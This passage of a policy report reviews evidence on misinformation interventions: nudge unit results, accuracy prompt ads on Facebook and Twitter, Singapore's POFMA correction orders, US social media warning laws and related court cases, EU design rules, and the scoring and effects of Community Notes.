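| Average rise in the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |
| The same rise relative to the control group | 33.4 percent | 8.0 percent |
| Extra people per 10,000 | 870 | 140 |

DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the gap, or roughly 5 of the 7.3 points, to selective publication in the academic sample, made worse by small trials. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges. Data Colada calculates that removing a single paper about banana pricing lowers the academic average from 8.7 to 6.4 points.

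The nudge units' figure is the most trustworthy average in this debate, because a complete record needs no correction for missing studies. It is small but clearly above zero, which counts against reading the letters of 2022 as proof that nudges do nothing. DellaVigna and Linos excluded changes to defaults, the strongest tool, and the units mostly used reminders, simpler wording and information about what other people do. An extra 140 people in 10,000 may well justify an email that costs almost nothing to send, but that is far fewer than the 870 a council would expect from the journal results.

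### Accuracy prompts as advertisements

The effects found in early studies of accuracy prompts were also at risk of shrinking at scale. Pennycook and Rand found that the prompts reduced intentions to share false headlines by 10 percent on average. That average included unpublished experiments, so publication bias was not the main concern. But survey participants have to look at the prompt, while people on their phones can ignore it.

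Lin, Garro and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*, put prompts into the advertising slots of two real platforms. A team at Meta ran the Facebook trial with 33,043,471 American users between 19 January and 10 February 2023. Over the three weeks, prompts replaced about three ordinary advertisements for each user in the treatment group, while the control group saw ordinary advertisements in those slots. The prompts were tips for thinking critically before sharing, a nine-second video or a poll about the importance of accuracy. The team counted a post as misinformation if fact-checkers, a panel of Facebook users or Meta's own detection software had flagged it.

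People who had shared misinformation in the week before the trial were 2.6 percent less likely, in relative terms, to share any in the hour after their first prompt. If 500 of 10,000 such users would otherwise have shared misinformation in that hour, the prompt would stop 13 of them, a fall of 0.13 percentage points. Only 6.5 percent of the users in the trial had shared misinformation in the week before it, although Meta had deliberately included extra people who did so repeatedly. At the same hypothetical rate, showing the prompt to 10,000 users from the whole sample would stop about one person from sharing misinformation.

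The prompt did not significantly change how many other posts people shared, so it seems to have worked as Pennycook and Rand's account predicts. Twitter's quote-tweet box, by contrast, slowed all sharing. But over the full three weeks, the researchers found no significant difference in the sharing of misinformation either. This doesn't contradict the first-hour result. If each prompt works for about an hour, three of them affect a tiny part of the time people spend on Facebook, and ordinary variation over three weeks would hide the change. A platform could not expect much from an occasional prompt, however many people saw it.

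Lin and colleagues tested frequent prompts on Twitter between October 2021 and April 2022, using 50 different video ads so that people would not get used to them. They selected users who had recently shared links to low-quality news sites, phrases about a "deep state" or hashtags supporting a protest in Canada against vaccine rules. Across three experiments with 75,763 users, the treatment group shared 3.7 percent less low-quality content than the control group over 8 to 22 days. Only about 60 percent of the treatment group saw any of the ads, and Lin and colleagues estimate a 6.3 percent reduction among those who did. The effect did not fade during the campaigns and did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

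A fourth Twitter experiment tested the prompts on 81,290 users who had shared low-quality links in the past but not recently. The prompts had no significant effect on them, and when the researchers pooled all four experiments, the overall effect was no longer significant. They had a good reason to treat this group separately, since prompts cannot reduce sharing among people who were not going to share such links anyway, and the Facebook trial showed the same difference. But the 3.7 percent figure applies only to active sharers of low-quality content. The researchers also found no significant change in the fraction of users' tweets that were low-quality, a measure closer to what people reading those users' feeds would notice.

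The effects on both platforms were therefore smaller than in surveys, partly because people scroll past advertisements and partly because the researchers could identify misinformation only roughly, which tends to make a real effect look smaller. A prompt that fills the screen might do better. Lin and colleagues also argue that small changes add up as a post spreads. In the earlier example of a post that ends up with 10 shares, a 2.6 percent fall at each step would leave about 8. But everyone in the chain would need to have seen a prompt within the hour, which advertising cannot achieve.

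### Advertisements that changed almost nothing

Kurek, Budak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow Nudges without Budges*, tried to avoid the need for constant reminders. They reasoned that people rarely unfollow accounts, so someone persuaded once to follow a reliable source would keep seeing its posts. In February 2025 they bought advertisements on X aimed at followers of five widely followed accounts that had spread health claims PolitiFact rated as false. Half of the advertisements suggested following the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, and half suggested Those Nerdy Girls, a group of women scientists who explain health research to the public. Some simply invited people to follow the account, and others urged them to break out of their information bubble.

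The advertisements appeared 28,582 times and received 296 clicks (1.04 percent), which is about normal for advertising on X. The message about bubbles, combined with the CDC, did best at 1.56 percent. After clicking, people still had to press the follow button. X no longer gave researchers affordable access to lists of followers, and the CDC declined to share its own, so Kurek and colleagues could count new followers only for Those Nerdy Girls. They counted three, at a cost of about 164 dollars each.

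Three follows from 118 clicks is about 2.5 percent. If the 178 clicks on the CDC's advertisements led to follows at the same rate, they produced four or five more. Even if the true number were several times higher, the result would still be poor. In a follow-up survey of 400 X users with doubts about vaccines or science, many said that they distrusted the CDC, had never heard of Those Nerdy Girls or did not act on advertisements. The trial is therefore better evidence about advertisements than about following. A platform could put a reliable account at the top of its list of suggestions, where people already look for accounts to follow, but Kurek and colleagues did not test that.

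A much larger campaign on the same platform tested inoculation, which means teaching people to recognise a manipulation technique before they meet it. Inoculation is a boost rather than a nudge because it tries to improve people's skills. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behavior* reports two trials that targeted a total of 967,640 users with either a video about emotional manipulation or an unrelated video. None of the predictions the researchers had registered in advance came true. Users targeted with the manipulation video posted and retweeted much as the others did. The researchers mostly blame X's loose matching of advertisements to accounts, which left them unsure who had seen what.

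When the researchers counted posts over the first hour, the first 6 hours or the first 24 hours, and varied the statistical analysis, they could obtain significant effects in opposite directions. The video cannot have made people both better and worse, so at least some of these effects were noise. If a team tests four outcomes over five time windows and the video does nothing, each of the 20 tests has a 5 percent chance of a significant result by accident. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 64 percent. Overlapping windows make it somewhat lower, but a team that reported only its best window would still have a good chance of publishing a false positive.

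This is a reason to examine the Facebook result closely, since it also appears in one time window and not in another. Two points support it. The theory behind accuracy prompts predicts a short-lived effect, so the first hour is a natural window to choose before seeing any data, and a result as strong as the one among recent sharers would arise by chance only about 4 times in 1,000. The Twitter experiments, which ran more than a year earlier on a different platform, had also found a small reduction, over a week or more. A replication by a team outside Meta would be more reassuring still, but few outsiders can reach 33 million users.

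### Individual measures and systemic ones

Weak results led some leading researchers to doubt the whole approach. In *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022), the psychologist Nick Chater and the economist George Loewenstein argued that much work in their field, including their own earlier work, had mistakenly used the "i-frame", which locates social problems in individuals' choices and tries to improve those choices without changing the system. The "s-frame" looks at the rules, taxes and institutions within which people choose. Bubb and Pildes had complained in 2014 that nudges were often too weak. Chater and Loewenstein added that even a nudge that works a little can do harm if it draws attention and political support away from a stronger measure.

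Chater and Loewenstein pointed out that companies opposed to regulation have long encouraged the public to think in the i-frame, which treats social problems as matters of individual behaviour. The oil company BP, for instance, popularised the idea that people should calculate their carbon footprints. Their best evidence that nudges can reduce support for stronger policies came from six experiments by Loewenstein, David Hagmann and Emily Ho. People were less willing to back a carbon tax when they also had the option of a nudge that enrolled households in green energy by default.

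The argument applies easily to social media, although a carbon tax is very different from a share button. Accuracy prompts are meant to correct users' lapses of attention. They don't change the feed ranking or the advertising income that reward whoever attracts the most clicks. Kurek and colleagues mention a measure that did target such incentives, Facebook's ban on advertising by fake news sites after the 2016 election. Over the next two years, engagement with fake news on Facebook fell by 60 percent relative to shares on Twitter, far more than any prompt has achieved. But the ban wasn't randomised and Facebook made other changes in the same period, so this comparison is much weaker evidence of cause and effect than a trial.

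Other researchers replied in the same journal. Michael Hallsworth of the Behavioural Insights Team wrote that Chater and Loewenstein had misunderstood the work of people in his field, who also advise governments on the design of rules and taxes. Lina Koppel, Jay Van Bavel and colleagues argued that individual action can increase support for systemic change when people come to see that action as part of who they are. The synthesis by Hu and colleagues also recommends nudges as a complement to structural measures and incentives.

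The two frames also overlap, because a law requiring platforms to show prompts would change the system by mandating a nudge. Officials could misuse a rule about speech, which is also a reason to accept a weaker tool against false posts. Regulating the advertising income of fake news sites is easier to justify than regulating the posts themselves, because officials would not need to judge individual posts.

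Whether nudges reduce support for stronger measures probably depends on what people believe the nudges can do. In the carbon tax experiments, support for the tax recovered when researchers told people how little the green default would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. A company that introduces accuracy prompts while lawmakers are considering a bill could publish the expected effect, such as 13 fewer people sharing misinformation for every 10,000 who shared it the week before.

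## 2019 to 2026: Laws that require corrections and warnings

Legislators who think voluntary prompts are too weak can require platforms to show prompts. Singapore's government has ordered corrections beside online posts since 2019, and at least four American states have passed laws that make social media companies warn users about mental health risks. The European Union and California also regulate feeds and default settings.

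### Whom a law compels

A law aimed at the post about boiling tap water could bind the woman who shared it, the platform or her friends. An official might order her or the platform to add a notice saying that boiling does not remove lead. Either way, her friends could skip the notice, believe the post and pass it on. For them the notice would be both a correction and a nudge, even though whoever was ordered to add it could be penalised for refusing. The law would compel her friends only if it punished them for sharing the post or stopped them from reading it.

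Sunstein's surveys suggest that people accept this arrangement more readily than a mandate on themselves, though he asked about savings plans, not platforms. But a law that leaves readers free to choose can still reduce what they have to choose from, because some people will not post if they face a fine or prison.

### Singapore's correction orders

Singapore's parliament passed the *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2019), known as POFMA, in May 2019, and it took effect that October. The Act lets any minister order a correction if someone has communicated a false statement of fact in Singapore and the minister thinks an order is in the public interest. A statement counts as false if it is partly misleading, or misleading in its context. The public interest includes health, security and elections, but also preventing a loss of public confidence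 in the government, so ministers can rule on claims about their own conduct. During an election, senior civil servants exercise this power instead.

The main order is a correction direction, which requires the person who posted the claim to publish, at their own expense, a notice that calls the claim false, states or links to the facts, or does both. The original post stays up. The woman who posted about lead could receive such an order even though she believed her claim, because ministers do not have to show that she knew it was false.

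Goh (2024) reports in *Govt to continue studying if levers beyond Pofma are needed* that the government typically turns to the platform if the notice does not appear within about a day. The table gives the official counts from the POFMA Office's *POFMA Action Taken Up To 1 Jul 2026* (2026).

| Order | Who must act | What they must do | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction direction | The person who posted | Add a notice | 146 |
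| Targeted correction direction | The platform | Show a notice to users in Singapore who open the post | 39 |
| General correction direction | Designated platforms, newspapers, broadcasters or telecoms companies | Carry a notice to all their users or readers | 5 |
| Stop communication direction | The person who posted | Take the claim down | 0 |
| Disabling direction | The platform | Block the post in Singapore | 0 |

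Ministers have therefore never used their two powers to remove a particular claim, but the government has eight times ordered companies to block whole websites or pages.

Parts of the Act fit the research on corrections fairly well. A platform's notice must be conspicuous and close to the false statement, and a link alone is not enough. Ministers can also order designated platforms to notify users who saw the post before the notice was added, a way of reaching earlier readers that fact-checkers lack.

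The orders are slower than the design suggests. Goh's newspaper, the Straits Times, found that the most common gap between a post and an order in the first five years was one day, but the average was 6.25 days. Suppose a post will eventually have 10,000 readers, and each day half of the remaining readers see it. A notice after one day would appear in time for 5,000 readers, and a notice after six days for about 160. A minister told parliament that the notice should reach at least as many people as the falsehood but that this is often difficult, according to the Leader of the Opposition's *Inclusion of POFMA Correction Direction on Main Page of Asia Sentinel Website* (2023).

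### Penalties and appeals

Someone who ignores a correction direction without a reasonable excuse risks a fine of up to 20,000 Singapore dollars, a year in prison or both. A platform that ignores a targeted direction risks a fine of up to 1 million dollars, plus up to 100,000 for each day it continues after conviction. A separate offence covers people who spread a falsehood that they know, or have reason to believe, is false and likely to do certain kinds of harm. The maximum prison term is five years, or ten if they used bots or fake accounts to spread it faster.

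A person who objects must ask the same minister to change or cancel the order before she can appeal to the High Court. The court can set a correction direction aside only if she did not communicate the statement, if it was true or not a statement of fact, or if she cannot technically comply. It cannot do so because the minister misjudged the public interest. The order stays in force in the meantime, so she has to publish the notice while she contests it. In 2021 Singapore's highest court decided that the person who made the statement bears the burden of proof. A laboratory test can provide that proof for some claims, but a journalist who relied on a confidential source may be unable to prove a true story.

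By June 2024, ministers had received 14 requests to cancel an order and granted one, after the article's author had apologised and had it removed. Eight of the other recipients appealed. The courts dismissed six appeals and partly allowed one, and the eighth recipient withdrew. These figures might mean either that ministers are usually right about the facts or that the grounds are too narrow for most objections.

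The Act also applies to people abroad, but it is harder to enforce there. When Singapore ordered the Malaysian news site MalaysiaNow to correct an article, the site's editor refused and said he would publish his refusal where the notice should have gone, according to The Straits Times' *Pofma correction order issued to MalaysiaNow over article about drug couriers treatment*. Singapore can have internet providers block a foreign site that refuses, but then readers in Singapore can no longer choose whether to read the article, as they could if it carried a correction.

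### The printed correction of March 2026

On 23 March 2026 the government used a part of the Act for the first time, ordering The Online Citizen, an independent news site, and its editor Terry Xu to correct an article about the reappointment of the attorney-general. According to the Ministry of Law's *Issuance of Correction Direction* (2026), the notice had to appear on the publisher's websites, on its Facebook and Instagram pages, and in The Straits Times. The newspaper notice filled a quarter of a page and cost the publisher 10,400 Singapore dollars, according to *Singapore* (2026), a review by CIVICUS Monitor, a group that tracks civil liberties. Three days later a second order, about another article, also required a printed notice.

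Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2026) told parliament that falsehoods also spread by word of mouth to people who never saw the original. It said The Online Citizen and its affiliated pages had received 25 correction directions in six years and had continued to publish falsehoods. The publisher complied but rejected the charge. In its reply to the second order, *Analytical Inference Is not a false statement of fact* (2026), it argued that its statements were inferences and that obeying an order does not mean agreeing with it.

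Many of the newspaper's readers had probably never heard the claim, so the notice gave them the claim and the correction together. Experiments suggest this is mostly harmless, but it could not correct a belief they did not hold. The cost to the publisher matters more. Each notice costs 10,400 dollars, and a small news site may drop a story it believes to be true because it could not afford the notice if it were overruled.

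### The case for the Act, and the missing evidence

Officials defend correction orders much as Sunstein defends nudges. The POFMA Office says the post stays up so that readers can compare it with the facts and "decide for themselves what is the truth". Ministers have kept to this principle for individual posts.

Critics mainly object to who decides whether to issue an order. The Workers' Party, an opposition party whose MPs voted against the bill, wants a court to approve each order before it takes effect. CIVICUS Monitor objects that the Act has no public-interest defence and that ministers have mostly used it against activists and critics. Carol Soon, a researcher at Singapore's Institute of Policy Studies, also told the Straits Times that the orders generally go to prominent politicians and activists, but she read this as a sign that the government recognises their influence. Alton Chua,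 who studies information at Nanyang Technological University, thought the government had used the Act in a measured way, but he could not tell whether it had spared academics or they were censoring themselves.

Events in 2026 strengthened the critics' case. In March, according to CIVICUS Monitor, prosecutors brought the first criminal charges under the Act for spreading falsehoods, against Jay Ish'haq Rajoo, a government critic who posts on TikTok. In April they charged the activist Kokila Annamalai with failing to correct posts about a prisoner on death row. Both face possible prison terms, although the choices of those who read their posts were never restricted.

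No published study appears to have measured how the notices affect belief or sharing in Singapore. The closest evidence is a survey about the 2020 election, which measured opinions of such rules rather than their effect. Of about 2,000 people, 39 percent were confident that rules like POFMA had reduced false information online, 20 percent disagreed and the rest had no firm view. Experiments on fact-checks give some reason to expect the notices to lower belief in the claims they correct, but the fact-checkers in those experiments were not ministers defending their own record. Readers who distrust the government may discount a notice about the attorney-general more than one about a vaccine.

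Targeted directions apply only to users in Singapore, so the same post often circulates in Malaysia without a notice. A platform could test the notice's effect on sharing fairly easily by comparing how fast sharing falls in the two countries once the notice appears.

The Act may also produce the implied truth effect. The law professor Eugene Tan warned that people may assume a statement is probably not false if no minister has ordered a correction. The government took action in 92 cases between October 2019 and July 2026, about one a month, which must be a tiny part of what circulates, so a careful reader would not make that assumption. But people may give more weight to a government's silence than to a stranger's.

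### Health warnings in the United States

The American laws concern health rather than false posts, but they are the clearest examples of governments ordering platforms to show users a prompt. MPR News (2026) reports that Colorado, California and New York have passed laws similar to Minnesota's.

| State | What the law requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Information for minors about the effects of social media, or regular prompts to stop | Judge blocked it in November 2025; state reportedly dropped its appeal in December 2026 |
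| Minnesota | A warning to every user at every visit | Due on 1 July 2026; state not enforcing it during a lawsuit |
| California | A daily warning that minors can close, then a 30-second warning after three hours of use that they cannot skip | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| New York | Warnings to young users on services with features such as endless scrolling | Governor signed it in December 2025 |

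Minnesota's warning stays on the screen until the user leaves or acknowledges the risk, and nobody can turn it off permanently. A single warning is a nudge, because one tap dismisses it. But someone who opens an app 20 times a day would dismiss it 7,300 times a year, which would take about four hours at two seconds each. People are also likely to stop reading it, much as Twitter's users cancelled fewer replies each time they saw the same prompt. California's 30-second screen is harder to call a nudge, because the only way to avoid it is to leave.

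Minnesota changed the wording of its required social media warning before any user saw it. According to the *First Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) from NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta, TikTok and YouTube, the state health department first published four pages of possible warnings on subjects from sleep to endless scrolling. After NetChoice sued, the department replaced them with one message. The new message begins with an attribution to the state, followed by a statement that some studies link too much social media to anxiety, depression and other problems, and a crisis line. Platforms may add their own comments only if these do not obscure the warning.

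### How courts judge a compelled message

The First Amendment protects Americans from orders to speak as well as from orders to be silent. When a state makes a company carry a message it would not otherwise carry, judges usually apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The state must show that its aim is of the highest importance and that no less restrictive measure would achieve it. The second point is hard to show when the state could run its own advertisements or teach the subject in schools, and NetChoice makes this argument against Minnesota.

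Courts apply a more lenient test to some commercial disclosures. A state can generally require a business to give factual, uncontroversial information about what it sells, as long as the rule is reasonable and not too burdensome. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether social media warnings count as this kind of disclosure. Colorado told the appeals court that its notices were "factual, research-based information", according to MediaPost's *Colorado Battles Tech Group Over Media Warnings* (2026). Digital-rights groups replied that the message was neither factual nor uncontroversial, according to MediaPost's *Digital Rights Watchdogs Blast Colorado Warning Label Law* (2026). Both sides can find support in the science. The US surgeon general warned about young people's use of social media in a 2023 advisory, but acknowledged that most of the research was correlational, which makes it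 hard to tell whether social media makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers use it more.

In *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2025), Judge William Martínez of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado described the notices as "non-commercial disclosures", so the gentler test did not apply. He found that the law would probably fail strict scrutiny and issued a preliminary injunction on 6 November 2025, which blocked the law before it took effect, pending a final judgment. California and other states backed Colorado's appeal, but Colorado's attorney general dropped it on 2 December 2026, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2026), a notice from a group that had filed a brief against the law. The block stands, but no appeals court has endorsed the judge's reasoning, and judges in other states do not have to follow it.

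No judge had blocked Minnesota's law when it was due to start. The labels still did not appear on 1 July, and the attorney general chose not to enforce the law while the case continued, according to MPR News' *Pop-up warnings on social media* (2026). The latest reported step came in August, when the state again asked the judge to reject NetChoice's challenge. In *Government-Compelled Warnings on Social Media Platforms Face High First Amendment Hurdles* (2026), Calvert writes that laws forcing platforms to show minors prominent, repeated warnings are probably unconstitutional.

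An American version of Singapore's correction orders would be harder to defend in court than Colorado's law, because it would make platforms carry an official's verdict on a particular user's post, whereas Colorado wanted them to pass on general research about their own services. A mandatory accuracy prompt would also be a compelled message. A mandatory two-second pause before sharing would not be, if it displayed no text, though a platform could still argue that the design of its feed is a form of expression.

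### Rules on feeds, defaults and deceptive design

The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, regulates choice architecture more than messages. Article 25 bars online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or seriously impair their ability to decide freely. It names three practices on which the European Commission may issue guidance: giving one option more prominence, asking repeatedly about a choice the user has already made, and making a service harder to leave than to join.

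People also use the first two techniques for good ends. TikTok's prompt on unverified videos made the cancel button stand out more than the share button, and Minnesota's law would make platforms repeat a warning that the user has already acknowledged. Article 25 does not ban either technique outright, because the test is whether the design impairs a free decision. But a platform that wants to slow false posts in Europe has a legal reason to make both buttons equally visible, even if that weakens the nudge.

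The Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover. In December 2025 it fined X 120 million euros, partly because X sold the blue check mark that users took as a sign of a verified identity. This matters for misinformation because a check mark makes an impostor easier to believe.

Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each feed that does not rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict what someone will like. Platforms may keep the profiled feed as the default, so users who do nothing still get it. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to let Dutch users keep their choice of feed, because Facebook and Instagram kept returning them to the profiled one.

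Removing profiling from a feed does not necessarily make it more accurate. In an experiment during the 2020 US election, published by Andrew Guess and colleagues in 2023, Facebook and Instagram users who were given a chronological feed spent less time on the platforms but saw more content from untrustworthy sources. Article 38 gives users more control over what they see, which may be enough to justify it, but the experiment gives no reason to expect it to reduce false posts.

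California went further in 2024 by choosing the defaults for minors. Its law bars platforms from showing them feeds built from their personal data unless a parent agrees. By default, it also makes their accounts private, limits time on such feeds to an hour a day and hides like counts, and only a parent can change these settings. The rules therefore restrict children but act as nudges for their parents.

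NetChoice challenged this law too, and in September 2025 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit left most of it in place, including the private-account default. The judges found that NetChoice had not shown the restrictions on feeds to be unconstitutional as a whole. They applied strict scrutiny to the rule on likes because it singled out one kind of content, and they blocked it because they found that California had less restrictive ways to protect children.

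The ruling suggests that American courts are more likely to uphold rules that treat all content alike. A compulsory pause before every share might survive a legal challenge that would defeat a compulsory label on false posts, although the pause would slow true posts too.

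## 2021 to 2026: Corrections written by users and by AI

American courts make it hard for a legislature to order labels on false posts, but platforms can add them voluntarily. In January 2021 Twitter began piloting Birdwatch, in which users wrote the labels. The company renamed it Community Notes and expanded it in late 2022, and Meta adopted a version in the United States in 2025. AI programs have also written notes on X, formerly Twitter, since September 2025, and by mid-2026 they were writing more than half of the notes that readers saw.

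### How a note gets published

Anyone who enrols as a contributor can propose a short note with a link to a source. Other contributors rate the note as helpful (scored as 1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The note appears under the post for everyone only if enough raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

The software doesn't ask for anyone's politics. It looks at how people have rated earlier notes and gives each rater a number, the rater factor, so that people with similar records get similar numbers. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, report that on X this number closely follows political ideology, with negative values for people who rate like the left and positive values for people who rate like the right. The model behind the scores is:

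expected rating = average rating + rater's generosity + note's score + (rater's factor × note's factor)

The last term accounts for the approval a note gets because it suits a rater's side, and the note's score is what remains. In the period researchers have studied most closely, a note needed a score of at least 0.40.

Suppose two people propose notes on the post about boiling tap water. One says that boiling does not remove lead and links to a health authority. The other says the same but blames the lead pipes on a right-wing party. Each note gets ten ratings, eight of them "helpful".

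| | Left-leaning raters | Right-leaning raters | Helpful overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain note | 4 of 5 say helpful | 4 of 5 say helpful | 8 of 10 | 0.5 |
| Partisan note | 8 of 8 say helpful | 0 of 2 say helpful | 8 of 10 | 0.2 |

The scores assume that all raters are equally generous, that the average rating across all notes is 0.3 and that every rater's factor is either −1 or 1. The plain note averages 0.8 on both sides, which is 0.5 above the average. The partisan note averages 1 on one side and 0 on the other, so its midpoint is 0.5, which is 0.2 above the average. A majority vote would treat the two notes alike, but this rule publishes only the plain one.

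The software also pulls every score towards zero, with the largest effect on notes that have few ratings. If the pull were as strong as two extra ratings at the overall average, the plain note would score 0.42 with ten ratings, enough to appear, but 0.36 with five equally favourable ones. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who run the system at X, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that in practice a note needs about ten ratings to appear.

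Unlike an accuracy prompt, a note judges a particular post. Like other corrections shown beside a post, it may count as a nudge under the broad 2008 definition, but it works mainly by giving readers facts. It is not a mandate, because nobody has to write, rate or read notes and the post stays up. In Singapore, by contrast, the author must publish the correction and risks prison for refusing.

### What notes do to the posts that get them

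For *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026) collected 237,180 English-language posts from October 2022 to June 2024 on which users had proposed notes. People had reposted them more than 431 million times, and notes appeared on about 36,000 of them. The researchers matched noted posts with similar ones whose proposed notes never appeared, and compared how reposting changed once the note went up.

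Chuai and colleagues paired posts that received notes with posts that didn't, because reposting slows as a post ages. Suppose both posts in a pair get 100 reposts an hour before one receives a note. If the post without a note later gets 49 an hour and the one with a note gets 19, the note has cut reposting by 61 percent. The researchers found an average cut of 61.2 percent over the 12 hours after a note appeared, rising from 36.3 percent in the first hour to 67.4 percent in the twelfth. X's ranking software doesn't demote posts that carry notes, so they attribute the fall to users' decisions.

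Raters chose which notes appeared, so the noted posts may have been more plainly false than the comparison posts, and readers might have lost interest in them anyway. The two groups followed similar paths before the notes went up, which makes that explanation less likely. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar result by a different method, comparing each noted post with a weighted average of posts without notes that had the same earlier history of views, likes, replies and reposts. Reposts fell by 46.1 percent after the note, but views fell by only 13.5 percent. Notes therefore seem to change what readers do with a post much more than how many people see it. An earlier randomised test by the company had found that notes made individual users 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or repost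 misleading posts.

Notes had almost the same effect on left-leaning and right-leaning users in Chuai and colleagues' data, with cuts of 62.5 and 62.6 percent. People who had often encountered misinformation responded as much as others did. The cut was smaller for political and health posts and for posts by accounts with many followers. It was also smaller among people who had interacted with the author before (58.6 percent, compared with 68.2 percent among strangers), so loyalty to an author seems to weaken a note's effect.

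### Notes that arrive late

The median note appeared 18.1 hours after the post, when most of a typical post's spread had already happened. On average, noted posts received half of the reposts from their first 36 hours within 6.25 hours. Notes therefore reduced total reposts by only 14.9 percent, as estimated by Chuai and colleagues, or 11.6 percent, as estimated by Slaughter and colleagues.

The two sets of percentages are consistent because most engagement comes before the note. *Needs More Ratings* (2026), a paper on how X selects notes, reports that notes have historically appeared after about 80 percent of a post's engagement. If a post would get 1,000 reposts and 800 come before the note, a 61.2 percent cut in the remaining 200 prevents about 122, or 12 percent of the total. Chuai and colleagues calculated that if every note had appeared two hours after its post, total reposts would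 have fallen by 52.3 percent. After 24 hours, a note made no significant difference to total reposts.

Notes also lead authors to delete their posts. Chuai and colleagues could not see when posts were deleted, so they compared posts whose notes scored just above 0.40 with posts whose notes scored just below it. The notes were almost equally good, but only those above that score were published. A published note raised the odds of deletion by 94.3 percent. If 10 of 100 such posts would have been deleted without a published note, about 18 would be deleted with one. Yang Gao, Maggie Mengqing Zhang and Huaxia Rui made the same kind of comparison using posts from 2024 and 2025. University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?* reports that they found deletion 32 percent more likely, which would mean about 13 deletions instead of 10.

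Gao attributed the deletions to concern for reputation in INFORMS's *Can Crowdchecking Curb Misinformation?* (2026), a press release from the society that published the study. Leaving a false post online becomes embarrassing once everyone can see the correction. No one forces the author to delete it, but the pressure is real, and a mistaken note would put the same pressure on the author of a true post, so the accuracy of notes matters. Miller and colleagues cite a check of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines in which 97 percent were entirely accurate, though these subjects have good official sources.

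### Replies from individuals and notes from a group

In the Twitter experiment by Mosleh and colleagues, users who were corrected by public replies from single accounts went on to share worse content. Community Notes also correct people publicly, so they might have the same effect. *Differential impact from individual versus collective misinformation tagging* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of correction using 712,948 tweets that cited news sources, posted by 7,733 users who had received either a reply linking to a PolitiFact fact-check or a Community Note.

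The researchers measured how often users cited sources from the other political side and how far they strayed from their usual topics. Both measures had been rising before a reply arrived. Immediately afterwards, the share of tweets that cited the other side's sources fell by 1 percentage point, for example from 20% to 19% of a user's news tweets. Users also kept more closely to familiar topics. After a Community Note, neither measure fell significantly, and users' range of topics widened for a while.

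Kim and colleagues suggest that people attract critics when they venture into unfamiliar territory, because users with different views are then more likely to see their posts, and that a critic's reply then sends them back. But people straying unusually far from their habits would probably drift back without a reply, so the fall might be regression to the mean. To guard against this, the researchers also compared corrected users with others who had posted similar misinformation and were corrected later.

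The contrast between replies and notes is less certain than the fall after replies. The data on notes are compatible with anything from a fall of 0.8 points in citing the other side to a rise of 1.4, and the difference between the two kinds of correction only just passed the usual test of significance. The corrections were also not assigned at random. The same team's summary for general readers, *Individual Misinformation Tagging Reinforces Echo Chambers; Collective Tagging Does Not*, describes the replies as shorter, faster and more toxic than the notes. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for these differences. They think a correction may be easier to accept when people with different views have approved it, but they did not test this directly.

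### Meta ends professional fact-checking in the United States

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop paying organisations to check posts in the United States and would introduce notes instead. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said fact-checking had led to "too much censorship", a charge fact-checkers reject, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026).

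The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its content decisions, explains in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* that Meta built its system on X's published algorithm. Under the old fact-checking programme, Meta could show a post rated false to fewer people, stop recommending it and refuse to run it as an advertisement. A note triggers none of these penalties, so Meta gave up a system-level measure along with the fact-checkers' labels.

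Chuai and colleagues cite Meta's figures on labels for false election posts. The labels reduced total sharing by about 8 percent, while notes on X reduced it by 14.9 percent. Meta claimed that labels combined with down-ranking reduced subsequent sharing by about 80 percent; the reduction for notes was 61.2 percent. The comparison is rough because Meta reported its own results and the posts were different.

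Contributors can also add notes to opinions and to posts by politicians, both of which Meta had exempted from fact-checking.

### How many false posts get a note

Meta said in September 2026 that more than 1.4 million contributors to its American programme had produced over 50,000 notes, and that more than 200 million people in the country saw a note in July. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, pointed out that this is 0.036 published notes per contributor. The numbers also don't show whether the notes reached the posts that most needed them.

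The news site Indicator looked at Instagram posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had debunked since April 2025. Only 3.0 percent had a note, compared with 20.5 percent on X. Posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. A Meta spokesperson replied that notes label twice as many posts a day as the American fact-checking programme did, and that the system is newer than X's and needs time.

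Meta can label more posts than before and still miss most of those that fact-checkers would have chosen. Suppose fact-checkers used to label 100 posts a day and contributors now label 200, but only 3 of those are among the 100 that fact-checkers would have chosen. Meta would have doubled its output while covering 3 percent of the old list. Whether this is an improvement depends on what is in the other 197 notes. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians*, collected 6,519 notes that Meta published in the month before the November 2026 midterm elections. About a quarter concerned American politics, and some corrected politicians. Many of the 6,519 notes, however, offered opinions or unnecessary context rather than fact-checks.

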